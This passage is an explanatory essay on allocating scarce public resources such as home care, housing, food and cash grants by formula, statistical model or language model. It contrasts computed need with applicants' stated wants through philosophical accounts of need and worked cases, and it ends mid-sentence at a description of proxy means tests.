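# Computed needs and stated wants when algorithms allocate scarce food, housing, care and cash

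## How agencies allocate resources that run short

Public agencies and charities distribute supported housing, hours of home care, food, cash grants and other resources that are in short supply. Agencies increasingly rely on formulas and statistical models to decide who gets these resources, and researchers have begun to test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for the same job. These systems use recorded facts about a person to estimate what that person requires. This estimate, the computed need, can differ from the person's stated want, which is what they ask for, rank first or say they would choose. Below, "allocator" means the rule, model or AI system together with the agency that runs it, since a formula distributes nothing until an agency adopts and funds it.

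Computed needs and stated wants can differ on a single point, such as when help arrives. John Wilson, a 91-year-old Australian, sought government-funded help at home after falling ill with sepsis in September 2025. An assessor put his answers to a long questionnaire into the government's assessment tool, which returned a budget of A$58,000 a year, the second-highest level and more than his family had expected. It also gave him a low priority, which meant a ten-month wait. The family accepted the amount but objected to the wait, which his daughter told the minister was "quite possibly a lifetime" for a man of almost 92. While they waited, her parents spent A$2,000 of their own on a ramp and a rented fall monitor. Wilson died in late April 2026 and the money came through three weeks later, as SBS News reported in *'Never seen anything so complicated'*.

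### Why scarcity forces a rule

In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2022) examines scarce goods that are publicly controlled or regulated and that society has decided not to allocate by price, such as donated organs, help for homeless people and places in elite public schools. Which goods are excluded from the market varies by country (Iran has a market in kidneys). Institutions have at various times used lotteries, queues, quotas and influence instead. Das borrows the term "local justice" from the political theorist Jon Elster for the principles that particular institutions have developed for allocating particular goods.

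An agency without a formula can still follow a rule. Homeless services in the United States and Canada often worked first come, first served before governments required communities to assess and rank applicants, according to *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024). This rule favours people who hear of a vacancy first.

How much an allocation rule restricts help depends on how the programme is funded. An entitlement programme must serve everyone who meets its conditions, so its spending rises as more people qualify. A capped programme has a fixed budget or a fixed number of places. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, includes both kinds. People who qualify for nursing-home care under Medicaid have a right to it, but most home care comes through optional state programmes called waivers, which may cap enrolment,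 as Osman, Paul and Weil explain in *Calculated Need*. *A Look at Waiting Lists for Medicaid Home- and Community-Based Services* (Burns, Wolk and Watts, 2025) reports that about 607,000 people in 41 states were on waiting lists for such programmes in 2025, and that people waited an average of 32 months for services.

States can keep Medicaid home care within a fixed budget in several ways. *States' Management of Medicaid Home Care Spending Ahead of H.R. 1 Effects* (Mohamed, Burns and Watts, 2025) reports that 44 of 50 responding states capped their waivers in at least one way: 37 limited the number of participants, 37 limited spending per person and 15 limited total spending. When a state limits participants, people have to wait. If it instead admits everyone and caps total spending, it has to give each person less, and it may have no waiting list even though its residents need just as much.

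For that reason among others, waiting lists measure need badly, and the 607,000 figure is probably best read as a count of requests. Six states add people to a list without screening them for eligibility, and those states account for more than half of everyone waiting. Some families sign up young children years early, expecting that they will need a place by the time one opens. Burns and colleagues report that Ohio's list shrank by nearly 70,000 when the state began to assess the people on it.

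Agencies also have to allocate benefits that people are entitled to. States cannot use waiting lists for the home care in their regular Medicaid plans, but 47 of them require advance approval for at least some of it. The dispute is then over who qualifies and for how many hours, rather than who comes first.

### From application to review

Applicants can face a queue even before an agency assesses their needs. In October 2025 about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

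The assessment interview comes next. The most common questionnaire for older and physically disabled people in American home care, the interRAI Home Care assessment, has more than 250 questions. For everyday activities such as bathing or dressing, the assessor gives a rating from 0 (fully independent) to 6 (fully dependent), based on the most help the person needed in the past three days. If someone whose pain comes and goes has just had three good days, two assessors could give the same rating and both understate the help that person needs most weeks. Osman and colleagues make this point in arguing that agreement between assessors doesn't prove accuracy.

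Agencies may record the person's own account separately. In Australia, the client and the assessor draw up a support plan that lists the client's concerns and goals and the services recommended to meet them, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026). But a recorded goal affects a formula's result only if its designers made the goal an input. The American eligibility algorithms use the answers to only some of the questions that assessors ask.

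Australian assessors can then type the answers into an online portal, use an app that uploads them later, or fill in a paper form and copy it across afterwards, according to the department's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). Each transfer can introduce an error. Since 29 June 2026, applicants have been able to send back an assessment that contains a clear input error.

The formula converts the entries into a score, and the agency compares the score with a cutoff, the value at which help starts or stops. Osman and colleagues took the anonymised record of one person who had lost home care when Missouri changed its algorithm, and applied the rules of five jurisdictions to it. The person was ineligible in Missouri (9 points, cutoff 18), Washington, DC (7 points, cutoff 9) and New Jersey, but eligible in Mississippi (87.5 points, cutoff 50) and Nebraska. Osman and colleagues conclude that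 these algorithms are political and budgetary tools and do not measure need at all. One record is not enough to fully support that conclusion, but it does show that the cutoffs cannot all mark the point at which a person starts to need care, because the same person qualified under some rules and not others.

After scoring an applicant, the agency offers a number of hours, a budget, or a room at a particular address. The applicant accepts or refuses, and economists call a preference inferred from such a choice a revealed preference. The last step is a review of disputed results. Australians have 28 days to request one by post and can expect an answer within about 90 days, according to HelloCare's *Algorithm denies Melbourne man with MND critical home care funding* (2026). Americans who appeal a refusal of Medicaid services may go without care until the decision arrives.

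A cutoff can miss people in need and admit people who are not. Exclusion error is the share of people in need whom the programme misses, and inclusion error is the share of people it helps who are not in need. Suppose 200 applicants are in need, an agency has 120 places, and 90 of those places go to people in need. The exclusion error is 110 out of 200, or 55%, and the inclusion error is 30 out of 120, or 25%. If the score identified need perfectly, all 120 places would go to people in need, but the exclusion error would still be 80 out of 200, or 40%. So 80 of the 110 exclusions come from the shortage of places, and a better formula would not remove them. Measuring either error also requires some way of telling who is in need other than the score itself.

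### Eligibility, amount, form and order

Every allocation involves up to four decisions: who qualifies (eligibility), how much each person gets (amount), which good or service they get (form), and who comes first (order). A dispute usually concerns one of these.

Arkansas has faced disputes over both the amount of home care people receive and their eligibility for it. In 2016 the state replaced nurses' decisions with an algorithm that set the hours of home care for about 8,000 Medicaid recipients. A judge ordered the state to stop using it in May 2018 because the state had not given adequate public notice, the Associated Press (2018) reported. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account of the dispute by advocates, reports that the state's next system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care.

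People sometimes qualify for help, but not in the form they want. If an American meets her state's standard for nursing-home care, Medicaid will pay for a nursing home. If she would rather stay in her own house, she may be put on a waiting list for care there. Homeless services face a similar choice between a bed in an emergency shelter and a longer stay in transitional housing with a caseworker.

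Wilson could have nearly the largest budget and a low place in the queue because, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Australian system uses separate algorithms to set funding and priority. A government can also change only the order of the queue. Australia now gives urgent priority to older people with motor neurone disease, a progressive and fatal illness, and promises them full funding within a month of approval. The government expects the change to help about 600 people a year, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Priority aged care for people with Motor Neurone Disease*.

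### Hand-written rules, fitted models and language models

The motor neurone disease rule is a very simple algorithm that moves a person up if the assessor has recorded this diagnosis. Many allocators work the same way but with more rules. Officials or consultants choose the questions, the points for each answer and the cutoff. The Australian National Audit Office calls Australia's assessment tool "a rules-based algorithm", and the American home care tools that Osman and colleagues call automated include decision trees, tables and spreadsheets.

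A model fitted to data gets its weights from past records. The designers pick an outcome, such as whether a household will become homeless again within two years, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that best predict it. In logistic regression, a common method, the model adds up a person's recorded characteristics, each multiplied by its weight, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. At the front desk this can look much like a points table, but the weights come from the data. People still choose the outcome and the cutoff.

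Moon and Guha reviewed 58 algorithms from 57 papers on homelessness, published between 1998 and 2023. Thirty-five used generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, and only five used deep learning, the neural-network methods most people now associate with "AI". These were mostly research proposals, so the count only loosely indicates what agencies use. The systems in use are, if anything, simpler. London, Ontario, uses an AI model to predict chronic homelessness, while Toronto uses a triage questionnaire.

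A language model generates an answer from a written description of a case, without a published table of points. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave several models real assessment records from St. Louis, asked which of two households should have priority, and built a full ranking from many such comparisons. The rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the vulnerability scores already in use. They predicted caseworkers' actual decisions even less well than those scores did.

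Newer work by the same team offers a way to check for this before anyone relies on a ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count circular triads: sets of three people in which the model puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. If T is the number of circular triads and T_max the largest number possible for a group of that size, the coefficient of consistency is

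ζ = 1 − T / T_max.

A ζ of 1 means no contradictions. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would make about a quarter of all triads circular, which in a large group brings ζ close to 0. Kendall's τ measures how closely the rankings from two runs agree. On data from homeless services and emergency departments, Llama had the fewest contradictions within a run, Qwen gave the most stable rankings between runs, and DeepSeek often came in the middle on both. An agency that checked only for contradictions would therefore have picked Llama, whose rankings varied more between runs than Qwen's. Neither check can detect a bias that a model applies consistently.

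The conflict between need and want arises with all three kinds of allocator, because each uses a record someone else made and returns a result the applicant may disagree with. Unlike a points table, a language model can process a request in the applicant's own words, but someone still has to decide how much the request should count.

### What the rule is supposed to achieve

Das sets out the questions a designer has to answer. Which outcomes count as good, and how would anyone measure them? How would each person fare under each form of help? Given those predictions, which assignment does best within fairness limits? He also asks how incentives will affect people's behavior once they know the rule.

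Machine learning is most obviously useful for predicting how a family would do with each service. This is hard because records show only how a family did with the service it received. If few families of a certain type ever got transitional housing, the model has little data for predicting how other families of that type would do with it.

No amount of data will settle the question about outcomes. Das reduces a person's welfare to a single number, w, and describes three principles that institutions follow. An institution can help the person with the lowest w before help, the person with the highest w after it, or the person whose w rises most. In the invented example below, three people compete for one place.

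| Applicant | w without help | w with help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| B | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| C | 80 | 90 | 10 |

Using the same numbers from the table, an agency would choose A if it prioritized greatest need, C if it prioritized the best final result, and B if it prioritized the greatest gain. American homeless services mostly prioritize greatest need. Some selective public schools take the pupils who will end up strongest, whether or not the school helps them much, and doctors in wartime triage treat the patients whom treatment will help most.

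Das does not think that one principle is right everywhere. Transplant systems commonly put the sickest patients first, even though operating earlier on healthier ones might save more life overall. His reason is that people would otherwise come to feel that society could abandon them. Lay people also disagree about whom to put first. *Street-Level AI*, by Pokharel and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which 458 online participants chose which of two homeless households should get the more intensive help. Some tended to favour the household at higher risk of returning to homelessness and others the one at lower risk. Seeing a computed risk score pushed undecided participants towards the lower-risk household.

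The table does not include what an applicant would choose. Das acknowledges that his account assumes the decision-maker knows enough about each person and that people would rather have some allocation than none. Anyone who turns down a shelter bed is a counterexample to the second assumption. Applicants' wishes are considered under incentives, but mainly as a reason to answer untruthfully. People in Los Angeles have reportedly given false answers to raise their priority for housing, and Das points to research on how checking those answers later could make honesty the better choice for applicants.

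## What a need is and what a want is

The people in Los Angeles who reportedly gave false answers about their circumstances to move up the housing queue presumably did want a home, and many of them may have needed one too. An agency would be wrong to take a false answer as proof that an applicant doesn't want a home, or that they don't need one.

### Four uses of the word "need"

In *Taxonomy of social need*, Jonathan Bradshaw (1972) separated four meanings of "need" that British administrators and researchers had been using at the same time. His worked example is a council that wants to know how many of its older residents need public housing.

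| Kind of need | Who has it | How the council would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Anyone below a standard that experts or officials set | Survey older people and count those in overcrowded homes or homes without basic amenities |
| Felt | Anyone who wants the service | Ask the same people whether they would like to move |
| Expressed | Anyone who asks for the service | Count the names on the waiting list |
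| Comparative | Anyone who resembles the people already receiving it | Count people outside public housing who share the characteristics of current tenants |

Bradshaw calls the waiting list the easiest measure to obtain and the least adequate. It includes people who have since found a home and may leave out people who refused a first offer. Felt need depends on whether people know that a service exists. Comparative need shows only that one person or area gets less than another, and the better-served one may be short of help too. Normative need varies with the expert. Bradshaw adopts Ronald Walton's point that "X is in need" sounds like a plain fact but contains a judgement that X's state conflicts with the values of X's society and so ought to change.

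He then marks each person plus or minus on the four measures, in the order of the table. An older woman, marked + + − +, lives in an overcrowded house, wants to move and resembles the current tenants, but has never applied. A man, marked − + − −, has a satisfactory house but would like a different one. Bradshaw wanted councils to decide openly which combinations to serve, because a waiting list favours people who are articulate and energetic enough to get onto it. He suggests that a council might put the woman who never applied ahead of applicants whose homes already meet its standard.

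Computed need is mostly normative need. When officials write a points table and choose its cutoff, they set the standard, and the score measures how far a person falls short of it. A model trained on records of who received a service estimates comparative need instead, and it will repeat whatever preferences earlier officials had. Health authorities were already doing something similar by hand in 1972, when they compiled registers of babies who might need special attention, based on conditions previously associated with disability, such as a forceps delivery or an older mother. Models that predict a harm, such as a return to homelessness, combine normative and comparative need, because designers choose which harm to predict and the weights come from past cases.

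A stated want includes expressed need, and felt need once somebody asks about it. If nobody asks and the person says nothing, the felt need appears in neither the score nor the request.

### Need as a requirement for avoiding harm

Bradshaw's taxonomy sorts the ways people use the word "need". It leaves open what he calls "real need", which he defines only as need that it is appropriate to try to meet. To define need, most of the philosophical literature starts from the work of the British philosopher David Wiggins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he distinguishes two senses of the verb. In the instrumental sense, a person needs something for almost any purpose, as an arsonist needs a match. In the categorical sense, the meaning of the word fixes the purpose as avoiding harm, so a person needs whatever she must have to avoid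 it.

The philosopher Russ Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, restates Wiggins's account in terms of possible futures. Take all the futures that could realistically follow from this moment. A person needs x if

- she avoids harm in at least one of those futures, and
- she has x in every future in which she avoids harm.

Wiggins excludes far-fetched futures and those that involve unacceptable acts. A man with no shoes and no money needs money for shoes, even though he could steal a pair.

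On this account, a person's needs depend on the time and on what else is available, but not on what the person thinks, feels or asks for. Suppose a woman can no longer climb her stairs. A stairlift, a ground-floor bedroom or a move to a flat would each keep her safe, so strictly she needs one of these but no particular one. The need sets the range of adequate options, and she can reasonably choose among them according to her own preference. Much of the conflict over the form of help arises because agencies estimate the need correctly but then treat one adequate option as the only one.

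Wiggins also grades needs by how bad the harm would be, how urgently someone must act to prevent it, how far the need could change, and whether anything else would do instead. A need is vital when the harm is serious, the need is entrenched, and almost nothing else would do. For an allocator, urgency bears on who to help first, and the availability of substitutes bears on what form of help to give.

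Colton thinks the basic idea is right but Wiggins's version is too strict. People need seat belts and vaccinations, although many would come to no harm without them. In an invented case, a frail man has a 20% chance of a serious fall this year without a grab rail and a 5% chance with one. In most of his possible futures he is fine without the rail, so on the strict account he does not need it. People can also need help even if they would still be badly off with it. Two extra hours of care a week may stop someone's life from getting worse without making it good. Colton therefore asks whether having the thing would make the person's life, or its expected quality, better and closer to some satisfactory level.

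This suits computed need better, because statistical models produce probabilities and agencies hand out help in parts. But it also makes anything that slightly improves the prospects of someone below the satisfactory level look like a need, so an agency has to decide how large an improvement counts.

The political theorist Brian Barry rejected this whole approach. He argued that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to do Y", so the only interesting question is how much Y matters. Wiggins answers that the categorical sense of "need" already includes avoiding harm. Nobody would ask, for example, what a baby needs a clean nappy for. Wiggins may be right about the word, but an allocator can't easily avoid Barry's point in practice. A formula has to estimate what a person needs for a purpose somebody chose, such as staying out of a nursing home or not becoming homeless again within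 two years.

Colton's amendment makes the definition precise enough to use. A person needs something if going without it would cause her serious harm, or make serious harm substantially more likely, and nothing else realistically available could take its place. Computed need is an agency's estimate of need in this sense.

### Needs that depend on a desire

Some needs exist only because a person wants something. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, sorts needs by how much control the person has over the desire behind them. A collector who needs one more stamp to complete a set has a free volitional need, because he could drop the hobby. Someone with an addiction has a constrained volitional need, because he cannot get rid of the desire. A sick person's need for medicine is non-volitional, because she needs it whatever she desires.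 Frankfurt argues that only constrained and non-volitional needs cause harm when they go unmet, and that only these have the moral force people usually associate with the word "need".

A desire turns a need into a luxury only if the person could give the desire up. Assessors will find this difficult to judge, particularly for religious duties and long-standing habits, where an outsider may see a choice that the person does not feel they have.

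### The list of basic needs

Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to say what people everywhere need, in enough detail for governments to measure it. *Physical Health and Autonomy* (Doyal and Gough, 1991) defines serious harm as the "fundamental and sustained impairment of social participation". Feeling anxious or unhappy does not qualify. Doyal and Gough argue that anyone, in any culture, needs physical health and autonomy to act at all. Autonomy means the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It depends on mental capacity, understanding one's own culture, and having some opportunity to do things that matter socially.

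These two basic needs are too abstract to guide a budget, so Doyal and Gough add eleven intermediate needs. Gough (2003), in *Lists and thresholds*, links the first six below mainly to physical health and the last five mainly to autonomy:

- clean water and nourishing food
- protective housing
- safe conditions at work
- safe surroundings elsewhere
- contraception and safe childbirth
- appropriate health care
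- security in childhood
- close personal relationships
- physical security
- economic security
- a suitable education

An item is on the list only if it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture. Sexual relationships are not on the list because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them.

The goods that meet these needs vary from place to place, and Doyal and Gough call them satisfiers. Rice, bread and cassava all satisfy the need for food. Satisfiers of the same need share properties that apply everywhere, such as providing calories or shelter from the weather, and an agency can measure these properties. A system that counts calories or bedrooms therefore measures something real, but it can still go wrong by assuming that any good with the right properties will work for any person.

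Because autonomy is a basic need, an agency cannot protect all of a person's basic needs while ignoring her choices. Doyal and Gough also say that experts cannot settle the details alone, because a sound decision about needs requires both scientific knowledge of what harms people in general and the "experiential knowledge" of the people it affects.

*A Theory of Human Need*, Kate Soper's review of their book, raises a dilemma for any such list. If the list stays with broad goals, such as avoiding serious harm, few people will object, but it gives policy-makers little help. Once it specifies which goods everyone must have, it becomes useful, but people start to disagree about it. For example, everyone can accept "appropriate health care", but a state cannot tell from that phrase whether a woman who cannot dress herself should get ten hours of home care a week or thirty.

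### Why the minimum is partly a social decision

A minimum need is the level of a good below which a person can expect to suffer serious harm. Biology partly determines this level. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman needs 2,000 kilocalories a day for a healthy life and has only 1,500, so her claim is for another 500. But she could survive for a long time on less than 2,000. An agency can use physiology to estimate what will happen to her at each level of intake, but it still has to choose whether its minimum is for survival or for health.

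Philosophers who agree that need concerns harm disagree widely about where harm begins. David Miller sets the line at a minimally decent life in the person's own society. He counts food as a need everywhere and literacy as a need in any technologically advanced society. David Braybrooke counts as basic whatever a person must have to carry out the roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. Colton thinks a minimally decent life is too low a line for the ordinary meaning of "need". He points out that if a friend described her life as minimally decent, nobody would reply that they were glad things were going well. An agency with a fixed budget has a reason to prefer Miller's line to Colton's, because a lower line leaves it fewer needs to meet.

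What counts as a need also changes over time. In 1972 Bradshaw cited expensive central heating in public housing as something that experts thought tenants needed but tenants did not want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists central heating, refrigerators and internet access among things that people once regarded as wants and now widely regard as needs.

Officials must also decide whether a need still counts when someone is already meeting it. The Care Act, which governs adult social care in England, uses the word "needs" without defining it. Westminster council assessed a man as having no eligible needs and said that voluntary or private agencies could meet the needs he did have. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Judge rules against council on meaning of 'needs' for Care Act assessment*, the council lost after relying on a reading of "need" that excluded anything already met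 or easy to meet. On Colton's account, the court seems right to have rejected that reading, since a man whose daughter cooks for him every day needs his meals as much as he did before she started. It does not follow that the council must provide them. A formula that ignores the daughter's help measures what the man requires. Subtracting the hours she works gives the gap in provision, which would grow if she stopped.

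The minimum is still not arbitrary. Miller argues that needs can vary between societies and still be objective, and once a society has set its minimum, whether a person falls below it is usually a matter of fact. Differences over where to set the minimum also help explain why the same person could qualify for home care in some American jurisdictions and not in others. Paul Spicker, in *Needs as claims*, goes further and treats a need as one kind of claim on a service, which does not by itself decide who gets what.

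### What a want is

A want is a person's preference for one outcome over another, given what she believes about both. She can want something even if going without it would not harm her. Gough takes needs to be universal and contrasts them with goals that come from an individual's preferences and culture. In a later paper on climate change, he adds that needs can be met in full, whereas wants have no limit.

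Wants also depend on how an offer is described, while needs do not. A man may say yes to "a room in a supported building" because he pictures a lock on the door, then say no when he sees four beds. His belief about the offer changed, but his need for shelter stayed the same. An agency that recorded only his first answer would wrongly list him as wanting a shared room.

Different ways of finding out what a person wants can give different results. The simplest way is to ask. Stated wants are useful for planning because they can cover options that do not exist yet, but a person gives up nothing by stating a want and may be guessing.

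A revealed preference is inferred from behaviour. John Wilson's family paid for a ramp themselves while he waited for his care budget, which is good evidence that they valued it. Economists rely on such evidence and call demand "effective" when people are willing to pay. Bradshaw rejected this measure for social services because people normally do not pay for them. The measure also fails for a family without savings, which would have bought no ramp however badly it wanted one. Looking at whether people accept free offers avoids the problem of money, but it shows only how an offer compares with a person's other options that day. Removing people from a waiting list after one refusal therefore treats those who turned down a particular flat as if they did not want any flat.

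An informed preference is what a person would choose if she understood the relevant facts and had time to think. The philosopher James Griffin gives the example of scholars who must choose between a larger library and exercise equipment for their health. The equipment would meet a need, while the library would satisfy only an informed desire, since wanting it depends on aims peculiar to scholars. Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that others ought to provide the equipment when the scholars know the facts and still value the library more.

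Nobody can observe an informed preference directly. A caseworker can get close to one by explaining two kinds of housing properly and then asking the person again. A model that predicts what a person "would really want" produces another estimate, which can be wrong in all the ways that computed need can. Using such an estimate against the person's own request is a much stronger step than giving her information and letting her answer.

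### Reports of fact

A self-report of circumstances differs from a want, even when both come from the same person in the same interview. Suppose a woman tells an assessor, "I haven't been able to get into the bath on my own since March." Her statement is true or false regardless of what she wants to happen next, and the assessor can check it by watching her try or by reading her medical notes. If she adds, "I'd like someone to help me in the mornings," she has stated a want, which the assessor can't disprove by examining her physically.

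People often mix needs with wants. A woman who says "I need help with bathing" is reporting that she cannot manage alone, asking for help, and claiming that she would come to harm without it. She could be mistaken about the harm even if she is honest about the rest. In *Knowledge of Need*, Stephen McLeod (2011) argues against the common philosophical view that people can know their own needs simply by feeling them.

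Tools use self-reports to compute need, so a tool can ask a person hundreds of questions, use her answers faithfully, and still take no account of what she wants. Agencies that describe such an interview as listening to the applicant are listening only to the facts she reports. An assessor can also mistake a statement about wants for a fact about need. For example, he may take "I'm fine, don't trouble yourself" as a report about health when the person may be politely declining help from a stranger.

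Reports of pain and fear are the hardest to classify. An applicant who says "That building frightens me" is reporting a state of mind that nobody else can verify directly. An allocator can still use her report to estimate the likely harm of placing her there, as well as to note that she would prefer to go elsewhere.

### How wants can mislead

Deprivation can lead people to ask for less. Jon Elster, from whom Das took the term "local justice", called this an adaptive preference and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argued that the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them, so his indifference cannot justify keeping them from him. An agency that counts only satisfied preferences would see no wrong in doing so.

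In a passage that appears in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the economist Amartya Sen wrote that a hungry, ill and unsheltered person can still score high on happiness or satisfied desires after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". An allocator that relied only on requests would then give the least to the people who had gone without the longest. For example, an older man who has washed at the sink for three years may no longer think of asking for help with a bath. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum responds with a list of things that every person should be able to do or be, which governments should secure whether or not people complain of lacking them.

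Critics worry about who gets to decide that a preference is adapted. Serene Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, finds deep problems in the idea that adapted preferences are bad because they are not autonomous. If she is right, an official who wants to set one aside cannot do so just because the person's circumstances shaped it, and needs some view of what is good for people. In *Adaptive Preferences*, an overview of the debate, Khader warns that what looks like adaptation may be a different culture's idea of a good life or a sensible response to bad conditions. She suggests assuming that people generally want their own lives to go well. A caseworker who assumed this would respond to a puzzling refusal by looking for an obstacle before concluding that the person had given up.

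*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a woman who cannot feed her daughter and sees that she must marry a man with a steady income to keep the child alive. The article argues that a forced choice like this is not an adaptive preference. The woman knows what she wants, but her circumstances do not offer it. The distinction matters in practice because a better option would probably change her choice straight away, while a person whose desires have adapted may need time and encouragement before taking it.

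People also exaggerate, both in what they want and in what they report. An applicant who asks for forty hours of care in the hope of getting twenty is bargaining by overstating a want, while one who says he cannot walk when he can is making a false report. Checking records will catch the false report but won't stop the bargaining, which will continue as long as the agency cuts every request in half.

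Shame and fear can also lead people to understate their needs. Bradshaw noted that many people are reluctant to admit a loss of independence, and that stigma keeps some from claiming benefits. A mother may hide violence at home if she thinks her answer could reach child-protection officials. Both her request and the computed estimate then miss her need, because the formula uses what she said. A more accurate model would not help her, but a different interviewer or a promise about who will see her answers might.

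### What the applicant knows

Wants can also carry information that no assessment contains. In the early 2000s David Clark surveyed poor people in a South African township and a village about what they thought well-being consisted of. They mentioned income, job opportunities, personal safety, sleep and free time. Gough reports that Clark concluded Nussbaum's list had missed many of the harsh realities of ordinary poor people's lives. Gough says his own intermediate needs include all of these items, which seems generous, since none of his eleven headings mentions sleep or free time. The survey therefore revealed gaps in both lists, which philosophers and social scientists had worked on for years.

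An applicant also knows how an offer would fit into the rest of her life. She knows that the bus to the cheaper flat stops running before her shift ends, or that her brother, who helps her up in the morning, lives near the home she would have to leave. A questionnaire could ask about such things, but only if its designers thought of them beforehand. Often, the first sign that the record is missing something relevant comes when she refuses an offer.

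Disabled people know more than anyone else about living with their conditions, which is a reason to trust what they say. Some observers take the same experience as a reason for doubt, because they think people who say they are content have merely adapted. If an agency believes disabled people when they ask for little but doubts them when they ask for more, it is judging their statements in a way that always saves it money.

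### Insulin that a patient refuses

A man with type 1 diabetes refuses insulin. He will die without it, no substitute exists, and his need is non-volitional in Frankfurt's sense. *Absolute Biological Needs* (McLeod, 2014) discusses this kind of case and defends needs that hold independently of anyone's goals or purposes. In Bradshaw's notation the man is + − − +: experts recognise the need and similar patients get the drug, but he neither feels the need nor asks for insulin. He needs insulin and does not want it, so an agency that deletes the need from his record because he refused makes a factual error.

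It is still worth asking why he refuses. He may be afraid of needles, have nowhere cold to store the drug, or live alone and fear passing out from low blood sugar. In each case, he needs something else as well. If he understands everything and still refuses, his informed preference conflicts with his need. He needs insulin under these definitions, but that does not mean anyone may inject him. Autonomy is also a basic need, so forcing treatment on him would protect one need while undermining another.

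### A shelter bed declined as unsafe

A woman sleeping outdoors turns down a shelter bed because, she says, another resident assaulted her there. Her refusal shows only that she preferred the street to that bed on that night. If the agency codes it as "declined service", a model later trained on that record may predict that she has little interest in housing.

Doyal and Gough's list explains why, because protective housing and physical security are separate items on it and this bed offers her only the housing. On the harm-based definition, she needs a safe place to sleep but does not need this bed, because it would not keep her from harm. Her account of the assault is a report of fact, and it probably should raise her computed need, since it shows that the usual emergency option is not available to her. Her refusal is a forced choice between two bad options, and there is no sign that her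 desires have adapted to sleeping outside.

### Help to attend worship

An older man who cannot leave home alone asks for two hours of assistance each week to attend a mosque. Many home care formulas count bathing, dressing and eating, and would give him no hours for this. Doyal and Gough's list doesn't include religion either. Worship would fail their test, as sexual relationships do, because some people live healthy, autonomous lives without it. Nussbaum's list includes freedom of religious exercise, but that freedom does not obviously entitle him to an escort.

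Yet Gough also defines serious harm as "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the good", which is broader than the list and could include a devout man's loss of his mosque. Frankfurt's test also suggests that the mosque is a need if the man could no more give up his faith than a smoker could stop wanting cigarettes, though believers might dislike the comparison.

The case is easier if the mosque is also the only place where he sees other people, because company and some part in social life count as needs on almost any account. Worship is then the satisfier that works for him. An agency could offer a day centre as an equivalent, but he may get nothing from it. If he has plenty of company and wants the visits purely for worship, the request is closer to a want, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued that a stronger desire does not by itself give a person a stronger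 claim on other people's help. An assessor would have to ask which situation he is in, because the same two hours could meet a need or a want.

### An adequate diet that a religion forbids

A relief agency gives a Jewish woman who keeps kosher a food parcel that supplies 2,000 kilocalories a day, 800 of them from tinned pork. The agency counts her need as met, but she does not eat the pork, so she gets only 1,200.

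Every adequate diet must provide calories, and pork is one of many foods that can provide them. Her rule excludes pork without reducing her need for food. Wiggins's account can also make the rule part of the need, because it leaves out futures that depend on unacceptable acts. That is why the man without shoes needs money although he could steal. If eating pork counts as unacceptable because she finds it so, she needs kosher food. If only the wider society's norms count, she needs food and wants it to be kosher. On either reading, the agency should send her something other than pork, because food she won't eat doesn't prevent harm.

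Another recipient might dislike the tinned pork but eat it anyway when he got hungry. His dislike is a want, because it leaves no gap in his diet. A kind agency with money to spare would still respect it. The entry "does not eat pork" on an intake form would record both people the same way.

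## Estimating need: poverty, risk and expected benefit

A relief agency that packs 2,000 kilocalories into a food parcel is trying to fill a current gap. A housing office that scores people on their chance of becoming homeless again is predicting a future event. A charity that looks for the families most likely to prosper with a grant is estimating the effect of its own money. Staff at all three would say they allocate by need, but their models would often pick different people.

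### Three quantities called need

Let Y₀ be how a household will fare without help and Y₁ how it will fare with help. A model of present deprivation estimates how badly off the household is now. A model of risk estimates the probability that Y₀ will fall below some minimum. A model of expected gain estimates Y₁ − Y₀, the difference the help would make. In this invented example, three households compete for one cash grant.

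| Household | Monthly spending per person now | Chance of eviction this year without the grant | Expected rise in monthly spending per person with the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widow who owns her house | $30 | 5% | $5 |
| Labourer's family, behind on the rent | $45 | 60% | $8 |
| Market trader with no money for stock | $60 | 20% | $20 |

The widow is the poorest, the labourer's family is in the most danger and the trader would gain the most. An agency would put the widow first if it ranked by deprivation, but last if it ranked by risk or gain.

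On Colton's account, which combines risk and gain, a person needs something if going without it would make serious harm substantially more likely. The labourer's family needs the grant only if the money would stop the eviction. If the landlord has already decided to sell the building, the family may lose their home whether or not they pay, and a risk score of 60% doesn't show which situation they are in.

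Practical limits also affect which quantity an agency estimates. Researchers can check an estimate of deprivation with a careful survey, and an estimate of risk by waiting a year. Nobody can observe the same family both with and without a grant, so estimating gain requires an experiment or strong assumptions. This is probably one reason cash programmes mostly rank people by poverty, and just over half of the homelessness algorithms that Moon and Guha reviewed predict a risk.

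### How a proxy means test works

An agency can check people's incomes directly where most of them have payslips or tax returns. Where most poor people farm or work informally, it can't, and families have a reason to understate what they earn. A proxy means test instead predicts a household's consumption, meaning the value of what it eats, buys and uses, from things an official can see. Mexico, Colombia and Indonesia have all used such tests for large cash programmes. De Wachter and Galiani (2001), in *Optimal Income Support Targeting*, describe the common procedure, which comes down to four steps:

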